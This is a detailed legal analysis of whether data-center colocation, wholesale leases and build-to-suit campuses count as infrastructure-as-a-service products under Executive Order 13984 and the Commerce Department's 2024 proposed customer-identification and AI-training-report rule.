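# Colocation, wholesale leasing and build-to-suit data centers under the US definition of infrastructure as a service

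## The 2024 proposed rule and who owns what in a data center

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) providers rent out computing power, storage and network capacity, usually over the internet. The provider owns or leases the machines and keeps them running, and the customer chooses the software. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud sell many kinds of IaaS. GPU clouds, a newer class of company, mainly rent out accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs and TPUs) on which developers train AI models.

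In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American IaaS providers to identify their foreign customers and to report to the government when a foreign customer's purchase could be used to train a large AI model. Commerce's notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), starts with cyberattacks in which foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. Commerce's newer concern is that the same people could rent a large cluster and train models that assist or automate their attacks.

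In that picture, the customer rents someone else's computers, but much AI training is done under other arrangements. A developer can put its own chips in another company's building, lease the whole building, or have a campus built for it alone. Whether the other company counts as an IaaS provider depends on what it supplies, so it helps to distinguish the parts of a data center first.

### The layers of an AI data center

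The bottom layer of a data center is the land and the grid connection. The largest training sites draw as much electricity as a city, and the substation and the utility's supply agreement can take longer to get than the building. The next layer is the building, which houses the power equipment (transformers, switchgear, batteries and backup generators) and the cooling equipment (chillers, pumps and pipework). All of this could serve any kind of computer, and the staff who run it don't need to know what the machines compute.

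The racks, which are steel cabinets that hold the servers, come next, along with the network. Fiber links the site to the outside world, while much faster internal links let thousands of chips work on one model at once. The servers contain accelerators, ordinary processors and memory. Each server runs an operating system, and scheduling software decides which machines work on which job. The top layer is the training run, the job in which a model learns from data. It produces the model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned.

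Companies divide these layers in five common ways. In cloud rental, the customer uses the provider's machines. In colocation, the customer brings its own servers to a facility run by a host, usually alongside other customers. A host here is any company that supplies space, power and cooling for computers. Under a wholesale lease, one tenant takes a whole hall, building or large block of power for years. A build-to-suit facility is built to the design of a named tenant that has committed to lease or buy it. In a self-build, the AI developer does everything itself. The table shows who usually owns each physical layer and who usually controls the software and the training run, though individual contracts vary.

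| Layer | Cloud rental | Colocation | Wholesale lease | Build-to-suit | Self-build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | Provider or its landlord | Host | Host | Host, or tenant if it buys | Developer |
| Building | Provider or its landlord | Host | Host | Host, or tenant if it buys | Developer |
| Power and cooling equipment | Provider or its landlord | Host | Host; in a powered shell the tenant adds the cooling | Host or tenant, by contract | Developer |
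| Racks and network | Provider | Host supplies space and outside links, customer its own switches | Tenant | Tenant | Developer |
| Accelerators | Provider | Customer | Tenant | Tenant | Developer |
| Operating system and scheduler | Customer, on top of the provider's management software | Customer | Tenant | Tenant | Developer |
| Training run | Customer | Customer | Tenant | Tenant | Developer |

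In colocation, wholesale leasing and build-to-suit, the host generally owns only the infrastructure up to around the cooling pipes, while a cloud provider owns everything up to and including the accelerators.

The same building can also hold both a wholesale lease and a cloud rental. A GPU cloud may lease a hall wholesale, fill it with its own accelerators and rent those to an AI developer, which makes it a tenant in one contract and a provider in the other. The company that controls the chips may also not own them, because a bank or leasing firm may hold the title.

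### Identifying customers

Under the 2024 proposed rule, every US IaaS provider would keep a written Customer Identification Program (CIP), with procedures for collecting customers' details and verifying those of foreign customers. The provider would collect each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number, and the IP addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it considered requiring them too burdensome.

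The notice is slightly inconsistent about whose details a provider must collect. In the explanatory preamble, providers collect them from all existing and prospective customers. The regulatory text sets the full list as a minimum only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. For everyone else, a provider needs enough information to judge whether they are US persons. The difference may matter little in practice, since a provider must ask every customer for some information to find out which ones are foreign.

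The provider would have to verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Before opening an account, it would have to form a reasonable belief that it knows each one's true identity, using documents, other means or both. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. The provider's procedures would have to cover when to refuse, restrict, monitor or close an account if it cannot establish who someone is. The provider would have to keep records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

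The limit to foreign persons narrows the rule considerably. The Department of Commerce counts as a US person any citizen or lawful permanent resident, any entity organized under US law (including its foreign branches), and any person located in the United States. Once a provider establishes that a customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the customer-identification rules no longer apply to that account. An American laboratory that trains a frontier model for itself on rented American machines would not trigger a training report, however large the run.

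A foreign company's Delaware subsidiary is a harder case. It is a US person by incorporation, so identity checks would reach it only through its beneficial owners, who must be individuals. If the parent is a widely held foreign corporation, there may be no individual who owns a quarter of either company, and the outcome would depend on the meaning of "substantial control", a phrase on which Commerce asked for comments.

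The duties fall on any US person that offers an IaaS product, a term the next section examines in detail. US resellers also count as providers. Foreign subsidiaries of US providers do not, because Commerce agreed to exclude them after commenters objected that covering them would exceed the president's order.

Foreign resellers open accounts with American providers to resell their capacity, and the rule would regulate them through those providers. A provider would have to ensure that each of its foreign resellers maintains its own customer identification program (CIP), give Commerce a copy of any reseller's CIP within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knows that a reseller has not fixed its failings.

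Providers would also certify their customer identification programs to Commerce every year. Besides identity checks, the certification form covers the number of IaaS customers, the provider's foreign resellers, and the tools it uses to detect training runs that concern the government. A provider with an approved program for deterring abuse of its products could get an exemption from the identification duties, but it would still have to report training runs.

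Industry objected to much of the proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, argued that it gave too little guidance on what a compliant "risk-based" program would look like. According to The Record, cloud companies also told the government that the costs would be vast and that capable attackers would fool them with fake identification. The concern about fake identification applies more to a hacker who needs one cheap server for a week than to a company ordering thousands of accelerators, because an order that size normally comes with a negotiated contract and a credit check.

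### Special measures and penalties

The special measures would let the government act on the names it obtained through identification. The Secretary of Commerce could prohibit accounts or attach conditions to them if a foreign country has a significant number of people who offer or obtain American IaaS products for malicious cyber activity, or if a particular foreign person has a pattern of doing so. The Secretary would first consult the Departments of State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence, and weigh the harm to legitimate business. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply with a measure, which would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

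Violations would fall under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions. The maximum civil penalty per violation is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the underlying transaction. The fixed sum would set the limit for a small web host, while the maximum for a $500 million AI computing contract would be $1 billion. Willful violations carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

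### Training reports and the meaning of "knowledge"

A provider would have to report any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" if it leads, or might lead, to someone training a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The words "for, or on behalf of" would cover an American company that trains a model for a foreign client, and probably a Delaware subsidiary that trains one for its foreign parent.

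The Department of Commerce proposed to count a model as large if it meets the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or has other "technical parameters of concern". A dual-use foundation model has at least tens of billions of parameters and could perform well at dangerous tasks. The department left the technical conditions to later interpretive rules and said only that they might include a threshold of training computation. The proposal therefore contains no number that a provider could check a customer's order against.

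A report would be due within 15 days. It would identify the foreign person and give the training run's estimated number of operations, its expected start and end dates, the model of accelerator, how the trainer protects the weights, and any security incidents in the past four years that exposed weights or source code. A foreign reseller would report to its American provider, which would pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

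Four worked examples show how Commerce expected the reporting requirement to work. In the first, a foreign corporation signs a contract to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines. In the second, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the credits will go toward such a model. In the third, a transaction becomes reportable partway through because of changes to the training procedure or new findings about the model's abilities. In the fourth, the computers are in a facility that a third company owns. The American company that does the training must report, and the example assigns no duty to the facility's owner.

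The duty starts only when a provider has "knowledge" of a covered transaction. The regulatory text takes its definition from the export-control regulations, and the preamble gives a similar one. Knowledge includes positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts it had or its willful avoidance of facts it could have had, so a provider could not protect itself by declining to look. The text does not require providers to read their customers' code, although the annual certification is based on the assumption that they have some means of detecting large runs.

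Two passages in the notice make the standard unclear. The preamble's discussion of penalties refers to a provider that "knows or should know" of a transaction, which sounds closer to ordinary negligence. The timing clause counts the 15 days from either the transaction or the provider's knowledge of it, but does not state which governs when the two dates differ. A final rule would have had to clarify both passages.

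Under this standard, a GPU cloud that rents thousands of linked accelerators to a foreign AI company for three months could hardly deny a high probability of training. A data center host sees less, mainly how much power the tenant draws and who enters the building. But the host also negotiated the lease, and a tenant that wants hundreds of megawatts has usually explained why. Hosts of the largest sites would therefore often know enough to meet the standard. If they are exempt, it is because the duty falls only on IaaS providers.

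### From executive order to stalled proposal

The rule began with Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. The law firm Wiley compared the order's requirements to banks' "know your customer" duties in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021). The order directed Commerce to propose regulations within 180 days but changed nothing by itself. An analysis on the legal-blog network LexBlog predicted that the incoming Biden administration might take longer.

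On September 24, 2021, Commerce published an advance notice, which requests comments before a rule is drafted. It received 21 comments. Some commenters wanted the broadest possible reading of "provider", to catch as much malicious activity as possible. Others wanted a narrow reading that would exclude companies selling finished software or development platforms.

President Biden added AI requirements on October 30, 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which directed Commerce to require reports on AI training and to extend identity checks to foreign resellers. Commerce covered both orders in its proposal of January 29, 2024 and took comments until April 29. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025.

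The revocation of Order 14110 removed the authority for part of the proposal. According to the Department of Commerce, that order authorized the training reports and foreign-reseller checks, while Order 13984 authorized customer identification, recordkeeping and special measures. A final rule based on Order 13984 alone could still make providers verify foreign customers, but it would need new authority to make them report AI training.

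Order 13984 very probably remains in force, because the revocations of January 2025 applied to Biden's orders and Trump issued this one. Its powers depend on the president renewing the underlying national emergency over cyberattacks each year. The definition of an IaaS product also comes from Order 13984, so it survived the revocation of the AI order.

Commerce has not finalized the proposal, and there is little sign that it will soon. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed and not enacted, in a summary based on a copy of the document collected in March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* has listed it as "processing consultation" since the comment period closed, and neither tracker records a withdrawal.

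Because Commerce classified the proposal as a significant regulation, a final version would normally go through White House review before publication. The public list of rules under review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, had 187 entries in early December 2026. The only one from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that issued the proposal, concerned equipment for separating lithium isotopes.

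The regulatory agenda is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists three main actions for BIS, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones, none of which concerns customer identification by cloud providers. But the statement covers only the most important planned actions, and the full agenda can also include long-term ones, as the Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026) explains. The rule's absence from the priorities therefore shows that it is not urgent, but not that Commerce has dropped it. Meanwhile, BIS has used export-control law to require licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates that requirement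 to November 19, 2026.

Commerce has proposed to use the definition of an IaaS product but has never applied it. No provider has had to file a certification or a training report under it, and no enforcement case shows how the department would treat a host. Anyone asking whether colocation or a leased campus meets the definition has to rely on its text and the explanations and examples in the notice.

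## The definition of an infrastructure-as-a-service product, clause by clause

*Executive Order 13984* (Trump, 2021) defines an IaaS product, and the Department of Commerce copied the definition almost word for word into its 2024 proposed rule. The definition's first sentence contains all the requirements. The rest describes who usually controls what and lists forms of service that count.

### Requirements in the text

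To be an IaaS product, a product or service must be "offered to a consumer". It must supply "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources", and the consumer must be able to use it to "deploy and run software that is not predefined".

The word "consumer" is broad. The proposed rule defines a customer as any individual or entity that contracts with a provider for an account, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) likewise read "consumer" to mean a person or a business. Free and trial offerings also count, so the definition covers donated time on a cluster as well as time that is sold. Because the definition requires an offer, it excludes computing that a company does for itself, such as a developer training models on its own machines in its own building. Corporate groups are less clear, because each company is a separate entity and the definition has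 no exception for services within a group. An American subsidiary that runs a cluster for its foreign parent could well be offering a product to a consumer.

The resource clause decides most questions about data-center hosts. One kind of resource is enough, because the list uses "or", and the closing phrase leaves the list open. Lawyers normally read such a phrase as limited to things like those named before it. Processing, storage and networking are all functions of computer equipment, so the phrase probably doesn't cover electricity, cooled air or floor space, even though computers depend on them. The seller must also provide the resource, and a customer that brings its own servers already has processing and storage. A host will find it harder to argue that it provides no network, since it usually supplies at least a link to the outside world.

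The software clause separates renting a computer from subscribing to a finished program. A business that pays for web-based email uses the provider's processors and disks but can run only the provider's software. A rented cluster on which a developer runs its own training code easily meets the test. The test depends on what the customer is able to run, so a customer that could install its own operating system but accepts the provider's standard one still has an IaaS product. The customer must also be able to run its software "with" the thing provided, and a network cable or power feed alone cannot run software. Together, the resource and software clauses most naturally describe a seller that supplies the machines.

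The definition includes both "managed" services, in which the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance, and "unmanaged" ones, in which it is responsible only for keeping the product available. The second description sounds a little like a data-center host, whose main promise is to keep the power and cooling on, but an offering must meet the basic requirements of an IaaS product before either label applies. The definition also includes "virtualized" services, which split one physical machine among several customers, and "dedicated" ones, which give a whole machine to one person, as with bare-metal servers. Renting each machine to only one customer therefore does not take a provider outside the definition. There is also no upper limit on size, so the definition can cover one server or 50,000.

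### Changes from the NIST definition

Much of this wording comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the Department of Commerce. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance 2011) describes IaaS as one of three service models. The others are software as a service (SaaS), in which the customer uses the provider's applications, and platform as a service (PaaS), in which the customer runs its own applications on a system that the provider manages. Mell and Grance wrote for people who plan and buy computer systems, and they did not intend their categories to constrain how anyone delivers a service. Ten years later the president used a modified version of the IaaS definition to set the scope of a legal duty.

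| Element | NIST definition, 2011 | Executive order, 2021 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Processing, storage, networks "and other" fundamental resources | The same list with "or other" | One kind of resource is enough |
| Software | "Arbitrary" software | Software that is "not predefined" | Little or none |
| Control | The consumer does not control the "underlying cloud infrastructure" | The consumer "typically" does not control "most of the underlying hardware" | A customer may control some of the hardware, and perhaps all of it |
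| Setting | Part of cloud computing, which has five essential characteristics | No mention of the five characteristics | Long, fixed contracts with one customer can qualify |
| Named forms | Private, community, public and hybrid clouds | Trial, managed, unmanaged, virtualized and dedicated offerings | Bare-metal servers are expressly included |

For large AI contracts, the most important change is that the order drops the five characteristics in the NIST definition. In a cloud as Mell and Grance describe it, customers obtain capacity automatically, without dealing with the provider's staff, and reach it over a network. The provider pools its machines among many customers, expands or shrinks each customer's share quickly, and meters what they use. A three-year contract for a dedicated cluster, negotiated by lawyers, fails several of these tests. So does ordinary colocation, since a customer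 cannot obtain a locked cage of racks automatically. Both arrangements could therefore fall outside IaaS under the NIST definition. The order has no such tests, so it covers the dedicated cluster, and any argument for excluding colocation has to rest on the resource and software clauses.

The NIST document also helps interpret "underlying hardware", which the order does not define. A colocation customer controls its servers but not the site's chillers, transformers and generators. If those machines counted, the customer might not control "most" of the hardware. The order uses "hardware" where the NIST document uses "cloud infrastructure". The NIST document describes the physical part of that infrastructure as typically including server, storage and network components. If the order's phrase has the same scope, power and cooling equipment does not count, and a customer that owns its servers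 controls most of the hardware.

In a private cloud, one organization has exclusive use of the infrastructure. Under Mell and Grance's definition, that organization may own and operate the infrastructure, which may be off its premises. A company with its own machines in a rented hall could therefore run a private cloud for its business units. The company would be its own cloud provider, and the hall's owner would supply only the hall. NIST's categories do not bind anyone interpreting the order, but they show that the industry already distinguished the operator of a cloud from the owner of the building when the drafters borrowed the wording.

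### Lack of hardware control: typical or decisive?

Under the order and the proposed regulation, the consumer "typically does not manage or control most of the underlying hardware". "Most" allows the consumer to control some of the hardware, and "typically" limits the statement to the usual case. A service can therefore still be an IaaS product when the consumer has more control over the hardware than usual.

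In the preamble, the Department of Commerce described the same definition without either qualifier, saying that it "includes all service offerings for which a consumer does not manage or control" the hardware and instead contracts with a third party for access to it. Read literally, this description is too broad, because it would cover every kind of SaaS and make the software clause redundant. Someone with a web-based email account, for example, does not control the hardware and has contracted for access to it. Commerce probably meant to summarize the definition rather than replace it.

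Both passages can apply to a customer that owns its machines and pays a host for space, power and cooling. Under the regulatory text, the customer's ownership does not by itself exclude the host's service, because "typically" leaves room for an IaaS product whose consumer controls the hardware. The result depends on what the host provides. Because it supplies no processing or storage, its service is probably outside the definition, though the government could argue that its internet connection brings it within. Under the preamble, the host is outside the group of services that Commerce described, whether or not it also sells a connection, because the customer manages its own hardware and does not depend on a third party to provide it.

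Relying on the preamble carries some risk for hosts, however. Commerce's statement that the definition includes all services without customer control does not strictly mean that the definition excludes services with such control. That exclusion is a natural inference, since Commerce gave no other general account of what the definition covers, but Commerce could reject it without contradicting its own words.

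The preamble may also cover an arrangement that the text does not. Suppose a foreign company buys 10,000 accelerators, ships them to Texas, and pays the host to install them, administer them and give the company's engineers remote access. The company owns the hardware but does not manage it, and it gets access through a contract with a third party. This is close to the preamble's description of IaaS, which depends on control and does not mention ownership. Under the text, the host could argue that the company provided its own processing and that the host sold only labor. The inclusion of "managed" services weakens that argument slightly, but the host still has not provided the machines it maintains.

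If a final rule kept both passages, the regulatory text would carry more weight than the preamble, because American courts generally start with the regulation and turn to the preamble where the wording is unclear. "Typically" is clear enough, but the preamble could affect how courts read "provides" and "other fundamental computing resources," which are less clear. Commerce could have ended the uncertainty with a sentence about customer-owned equipment, and it did ask for comments on which products and services fall within the definition.

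Commerce has more freedom to narrow coverage than to widen it. Trump's order allows the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting security officials, to exempt any provider and "any specific type of Account or lessee" from the identity rules. An exemption for colocation would fall well within that power. Adding colocation would be harder if the order's definition does not already cover it. Hosts could object that Commerce had exceeded the order, as commenters did over foreign subsidiaries.

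### The preamble's examples and the idea of rented servers

The Department of Commerce gave three examples of services the definition would cover. Content delivery networks keep copies of a customer's web pages and videos on servers near the people who view them. Proxy services pass internet traffic through an intermediate machine, often hiding where it came from. Domain name resolution turns a name, such as a company's web address, into a server's numerical address. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, highlights the same three services and alerts technology companies to the "expansive" definition.

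The examples fit the software clause badly. A customer of a basic content delivery network uploads files, and a customer of a name-resolution service edits a list of addresses, but neither can normally install an operating system. Commerce seems to have cared less about whether customers can run their own programs than about whether the provider's machines do computing work for them, by storing, forwarding or looking up data.

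Commerce placed only one example, domain name registration, outside the definition, because a registrar supplies no processing, storage, network or other fundamental computing resource. A public website needs a registered name much as a server needs electricity, and every registrar uses computers to run its business, but Commerce did not think either fact made registration an IaaS product. This is the most useful passage in the preamble for a data-center host, because the same reasoning would exclude a company that supplies only space, power and cooling, even though its customers could compute nothing without it.

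The proxy example is less helpful to hosts, because if forwarding a customer's traffic is enough, a host that carries traffic through its own routers may also be providing a "network." The comparison is imperfect because a proxy customer buys the use of someone else's machine, while a colocation customer buys a connection for machines it already has. Still, the preamble makes it harder to argue that the network part of a hosting contract falls outside the definition than to argue that the power and cooling do.

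The background to the order describes IaaS products more narrowly. Trump described their customers as using "servers offered for rent or lease" while someone else pays to run and maintain the machines. The Department of Commerce repeated this description but said the customer avoids the "direct" costs, which is more accurate because a provider recovers its costs through the price it charges.

A customer that installs its own servers in a host's building fits neither half of the description, because it rents no servers and pays to repair and replace the ones it owns. The word "lease" does not bring in data-center landlords either. The order requires procedures for identifying a foreign "lessee or sub-lessee of these products or services", and those products are IaaS products rather than buildings.

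This introductory description is the best evidence of what the president's drafters had in mind when they chose the term, and it supports the reading in which the provider supplies the machines. But an introductory description cannot override a definition, and this one omits services that Commerce later said it would cover, such as name resolution, which is not server rental.

### American products and American providers

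The duty to run a customer identification program applies only if the provider is a US person and the product is a US IaaS product. A US IaaS product is one that a US person owns or that someone operates within the United States.

A Texas company that rents out its own servers in Norway meets both conditions, as does a German company's American subsidiary that rents out servers in Virginia. It is less clear whether an American reseller of capacity that a Norwegian company owns and operates in Norway meets them. The reseller is a US person, but the machines are neither American-owned nor in the United States. The answer depends on what it means to "own" a product that is a service, which neither the order nor the proposed rule explains. However, the Department of Commerce has written that it considers reseller accounts to be IaaS products, and an American reseller arguably owns its account.

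The exclusion of foreign subsidiaries appears only in the preamble. In most cases the regulatory text leads to the same result, because a company organized and located abroad is not a US person. Foreign branches of US companies, however, do count as US persons. An American cloud company's Singapore branch would therefore have to identify its foreign customers, while a subsidiary incorporated in Singapore with its own servers there would not. If the subsidiary instead resold its parent's capacity through an account with the parent, it would appear to be a foreign reseller, and the parent would have to make sure that the subsidiary checked its customers.

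The regulatory text and the preamble could conflict over a foreign-incorporated subsidiary that operates in the United States. The regulatory text counts "any person located in the United States" as a US person. The preamble excludes foreign subsidiaries of American providers and does not specify their location.

If housing a tenant's chips counted as an IaaS product, a large campus in the United States would meet the location condition whoever owned it. That would not be true of the host's sites abroad if a local subsidiary owned and ran them. For a campus in Virginia or Texas, whether the definition covers the host therefore depends on whether the host offers an IaaS product.

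### Commerce's estimate of affected firms

The Department of Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. For the lower figure, it identified a core group of about 25 IaaS providers operating in the United States and assumed that they used no American resellers. For the higher figure, it added all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau had classified as telecommunications resellers in 2020. Commerce acknowledged that most of these firms probably do not resell IaaS products, but it included them all because they conceivably could.

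Commerce evidently had in mind a small group of cloud companies and many smaller resellers. Elsewhere in the notice, it described a market dominated by four large providers, with no separate group for colocation companies, wholesale data-center landlords or builders of single-tenant campuses. Its cost estimates also fit this picture. They assumed that each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year that were subject to the rule, and that an operations manager would need about 20 minutes to check each one. Those figures are plausible for a company whose customers sign up online, but a landlord that leases whole buildings might sign a handful of contracts in a year and spend months on each.

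The estimate is weak evidence of the definition's scope, though. Its range is so wide because Commerce lacked data, and Commerce admitted that it could not easily tell how many small companies sell IaaS. It did not try to count the many small web hosts that sell virtual private servers, even though the definition explicitly includes those servers. Leaving data-center hosts out of the calculation shows that the drafters were not thinking about them, but it does not exempt a company that meets the definition.

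SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, thought Commerce's cost estimates were far too low. It applied the share of revenue that American banks spent on customer checks in 2019, about 5.2 percent, to $48.6 billion of American IaaS revenue and got about $2.5 billion a year. Commerce's highest estimate was about $172 million. Banks are a questionable benchmark, since SIIA itself argued elsewhere in its comments that opening a bank account is very different from opening an IaaS account.

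### What commenters wanted to narrow or clarify

BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, read the words "not predefined" as excluding both SaaS and PaaS, and asked Commerce to add that exclusion to the text. It argued that foreign hackers pose little risk when they can use only the provider's software, and that without the exclusion American companies would be at a disadvantage against European and Asian competitors.

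BSA's reading is convincing for SaaS but less so for PaaS. By Mell and Grance's definition, a PaaS customer deploys applications that it has written or bought, so the provider has not predefined them, but the customer cannot choose the operating system. Because the IaaS definition does not expressly exclude PaaS, the outcome depends on whether "including operating systems and applications" means that the customer must be able to run both or gives two examples of software. The next sentence of the definition supports BSA, since it describes a consumer with control over the operating system, but it also contains the word "typically", so it may not set a requirement.

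The Blockchain Association (2024) asked for confirmation that the rule would not cover miners, validators and others whose computers keep blockchains running by checking and recording transactions. The association argued that they run software that the blockchain's protocol already defines and offer no computing resources to a consumer. It also pointed to the definition of an account as a "formal business relationship", which most of these participants do not have with the people whose transactions they process.

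Data-center hosts could use only the procedural part of this argument, because they have formal relationships with their tenants, often in contracts of several hundred pages, and a tenant can run whatever software it likes. The notice did not discuss blockchains or estimate the cost to them, and the association argued that administrative law would require Commerce to do both, and to invite comments, before regulating them. Commerce's explanation of the IaaS definition does not mention colocation or building leases either, so a host could make the same complaint if the final rule were unexpectedly broad.

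CDT compared the IaaS definition with that of a "remote computing service" in the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law that limits when such services can disclose customer records to the government. The Act covers companies that provide computer storage or processing to the public, which CDT considered very similar to IaaS. Because the Act normally requires a subpoena, court order or warrant for such disclosures, CDT asked Commerce to drop the training reports or require them only from companies the Act does not cover. SIIA raised the same legal objection.

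A company that supplies only a building, power and cooling provides neither storage nor processing, so it would probably not be a remote computing service under the Stored Communications Act and would be free of that law's limits on disclosure. For much the same reason, it would probably not be an IaaS provider and would have no training report to file.

Other requests would have left the definition of IaaS unchanged but reduced the obligations attached to it. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, urged the government to drop the customer identification requirement. Failing that, he wanted the requirement tiered by a provider's size, complexity, products and risk, using federal industry codes to sort companies. He also proposed limiting identity checks to customers from countries of concern, or at least exempting customers from allies and close trading partners. The i2Coalition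 also asked Commerce to reconsider the proposal.

Industry codes could have given a building owner an easy way to show that it is in a different business from a cloud company. But a company's main business does not determine what it supplies under a particular contract, and some data-center companies both house customers' servers and rent out their own.

BSA suggested requiring reports on AI training only when a foreign customer gets access to a very large, defined amount of computing, such as the 10^26 operations mentioned in Biden's AI order. It conceded that a threshold would miss powerful smaller models and catch some large jobs unrelated to frontier AI. SIIA wanted to exclude fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, because the proposed definition of training covers any process by which a model learns from data. It also wanted to limit reports to cases where a foreign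 person's use actually results in training a large model. The proposed wording covers use that "could result" in such training, and SIIA feared that almost any purchase of computing would qualify.

SIIA said that IaaS providers normally see how much computing a customer uses and on what kind of infrastructure, but not the customer's model or training methods. It warned that intrusive questions could drive foreign customers to providers in other countries or to "less secure on-premises infrastructure". The warning about on-premises infrastructure makes sense only if the rule would not cover customers that run their own machines.

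## Colocation of customer-owned chips

In colocation, the host provides space, power and cooling for computers that the customer owns. Nobody disputes who owns the computers, so the only question is whether the host's services amount to an IaaS product.

### What the host and the customer each supply

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes a colocation provider as the company that runs a data center's supporting infrastructure. The provider supplies power, cooling, connectivity, physical security, backup systems and, "to some extent, hardware maintenance". Customers install their own hardware in racks the provider has prepared. Smaller customers use racks in a shared room, often inside a locked cage. Pilz and Heim estimate that colocation accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the world's computing hardware.

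The contract typically sets the floor space or number of cabinets, the power the customer may draw, the temperature and reliability the host must maintain, and who may enter. The customer brings the servers, accelerators, storage and usually its own network switches, and installs all the software. According to Pilz and Heim's figures, a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 accelerators draws about 10 kilowatts, so a customer with one megawatt of power could run nearly 800 H100s.

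The two best-known operators, Digital Realty and Equinix, report their business in similar terms. Digital Realty (2026) calls itself a provider of "data center, colocation and interconnection solutions" and, like a landlord, reports rents on renewed leases, which rose 6.1 percent. Equinix tracks revenue per cabinet, which reached $2,518 a month at the end of 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Equinix Tops 500,000 Interconnections, Raises 2026 Outlook*. In risk factors on Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, Equinix warns that chip shortages could delay "customer server deployments" in its data centers. It says the shortages could also affect some of its own products, so it sells more than space and power.

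"Colocation" can cover more than these filings suggest. INCOMPAS (2024), a trade association for internet and telecommunications companies, told another part of Commerce that colocation customers can "rent equipment, space, and bandwidth" from the data center's owner. If the equipment includes servers, the customer is renting computers even if the contract is called colocation, so classifying a contract requires checking who owns the servers.

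### Processing, storage and control of the hardware

The argument for excluding colocation from the definition is that the host supplies no processing or storage, the customer owns and controls the hardware, and space and power are not "fundamental computing resources". The host's network connections need separate treatment because the definition lists networks.

The premise that the host does not provide processing or storage clearly holds when the customer buys its servers elsewhere and ships them in. It is less obvious when the host sells the servers, and Pilz and Heim report that most colocation providers offer pre-installed hardware for purchase. Read literally, the definition would cover a server for sale, since it is a "product" that provides processing and on which the buyer can run any software. But that reading would also cover a laptop sold in a shop, and Commerce plainly did not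 mean to regulate computer shops.

Only context rules out that reading. The product is infrastructure "as a service", and the identity rules assume a continuing account. In announcing its advance notice in 2021, the Commerce Department described IaaS products as "otherwise known as cloud computing services" and said that their users avoid responsibility for the servers' maintenance and operating costs. A server's buyer takes on both. A genuine sale therefore probably leaves the host outside the definition, though a sale with monthly payments and a promised buy-back begins to resemble a lease.

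A customer that colocates its own chips controls the hardware, but that alone doesn't determine whether colocation counts as infrastructure as a service, because the definition describes the consumer's lack of control only as typical. The customer's ownership is mainly useful as evidence that someone other than the host provided the processing.

The government could also argue that the host has some control, since it locks the doors and can cut the power. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) recommends colocation over cloud rental for organizations that do not trust one another and want to run servers side by side. A cloud provider controls the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones, whereas a colocation host leaves customers "in full software control of their servers". The paper warns that a malicious host could still spy on the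 machines or plant hardware inside them. But a host that did so would be attacking its customer, and being able to break into a machine is not the same as managing it in any ordinary sense.

### Power, cooling and space

Supplying electricity to computers should not by itself make a company an IaaS provider, though a government lawyer could argue that electricity falls under the open phrase that ends the definition's list, "other fundamental computing resources." If everything a computer needs were a computing resource, the electric utility that serves the building would be an IaaS provider, and so would the owner of the land. Commerce rejected that kind of reasoning when it excluded domain name registration, which a public website also needs.

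The industry's own vocabulary also supports reading the definition to exclude power and cooling. Pilz and Heim, who wrote before the 2024 proposal and had no stake in its definition, class both as "supporting infrastructure", separate from "computer hardware". However, they also class network equipment as supporting infrastructure, so a host that supplies only supporting infrastructure could still fall under the definition if it provides networks.

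### Network connections

Hosts sell many network connections. Equinix's *Annual Report 2025* lists more than 507,000 interconnections across 280 data centers and over 10,500 customers. Converge Digest divides the total into 437,700 cross connects and 69,500 virtual connections.

A cross connect is a cable that the host runs between two customers' equipment, or between a customer and a telecommunications carrier. The host doesn't own the machines at either end, and those machines do all the computing, so it would be odd to call the cable a computing resource. A virtual connection passes through switches that the host owns, and the customer can set it up through software. The host's equipment forwards the customer's data, much as a proxy server does, and Commerce said that the definition covers proxy services. Virtual connections are therefore more likely to fall under the definition, and they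 make up about one in seven of Equinix's interconnections.

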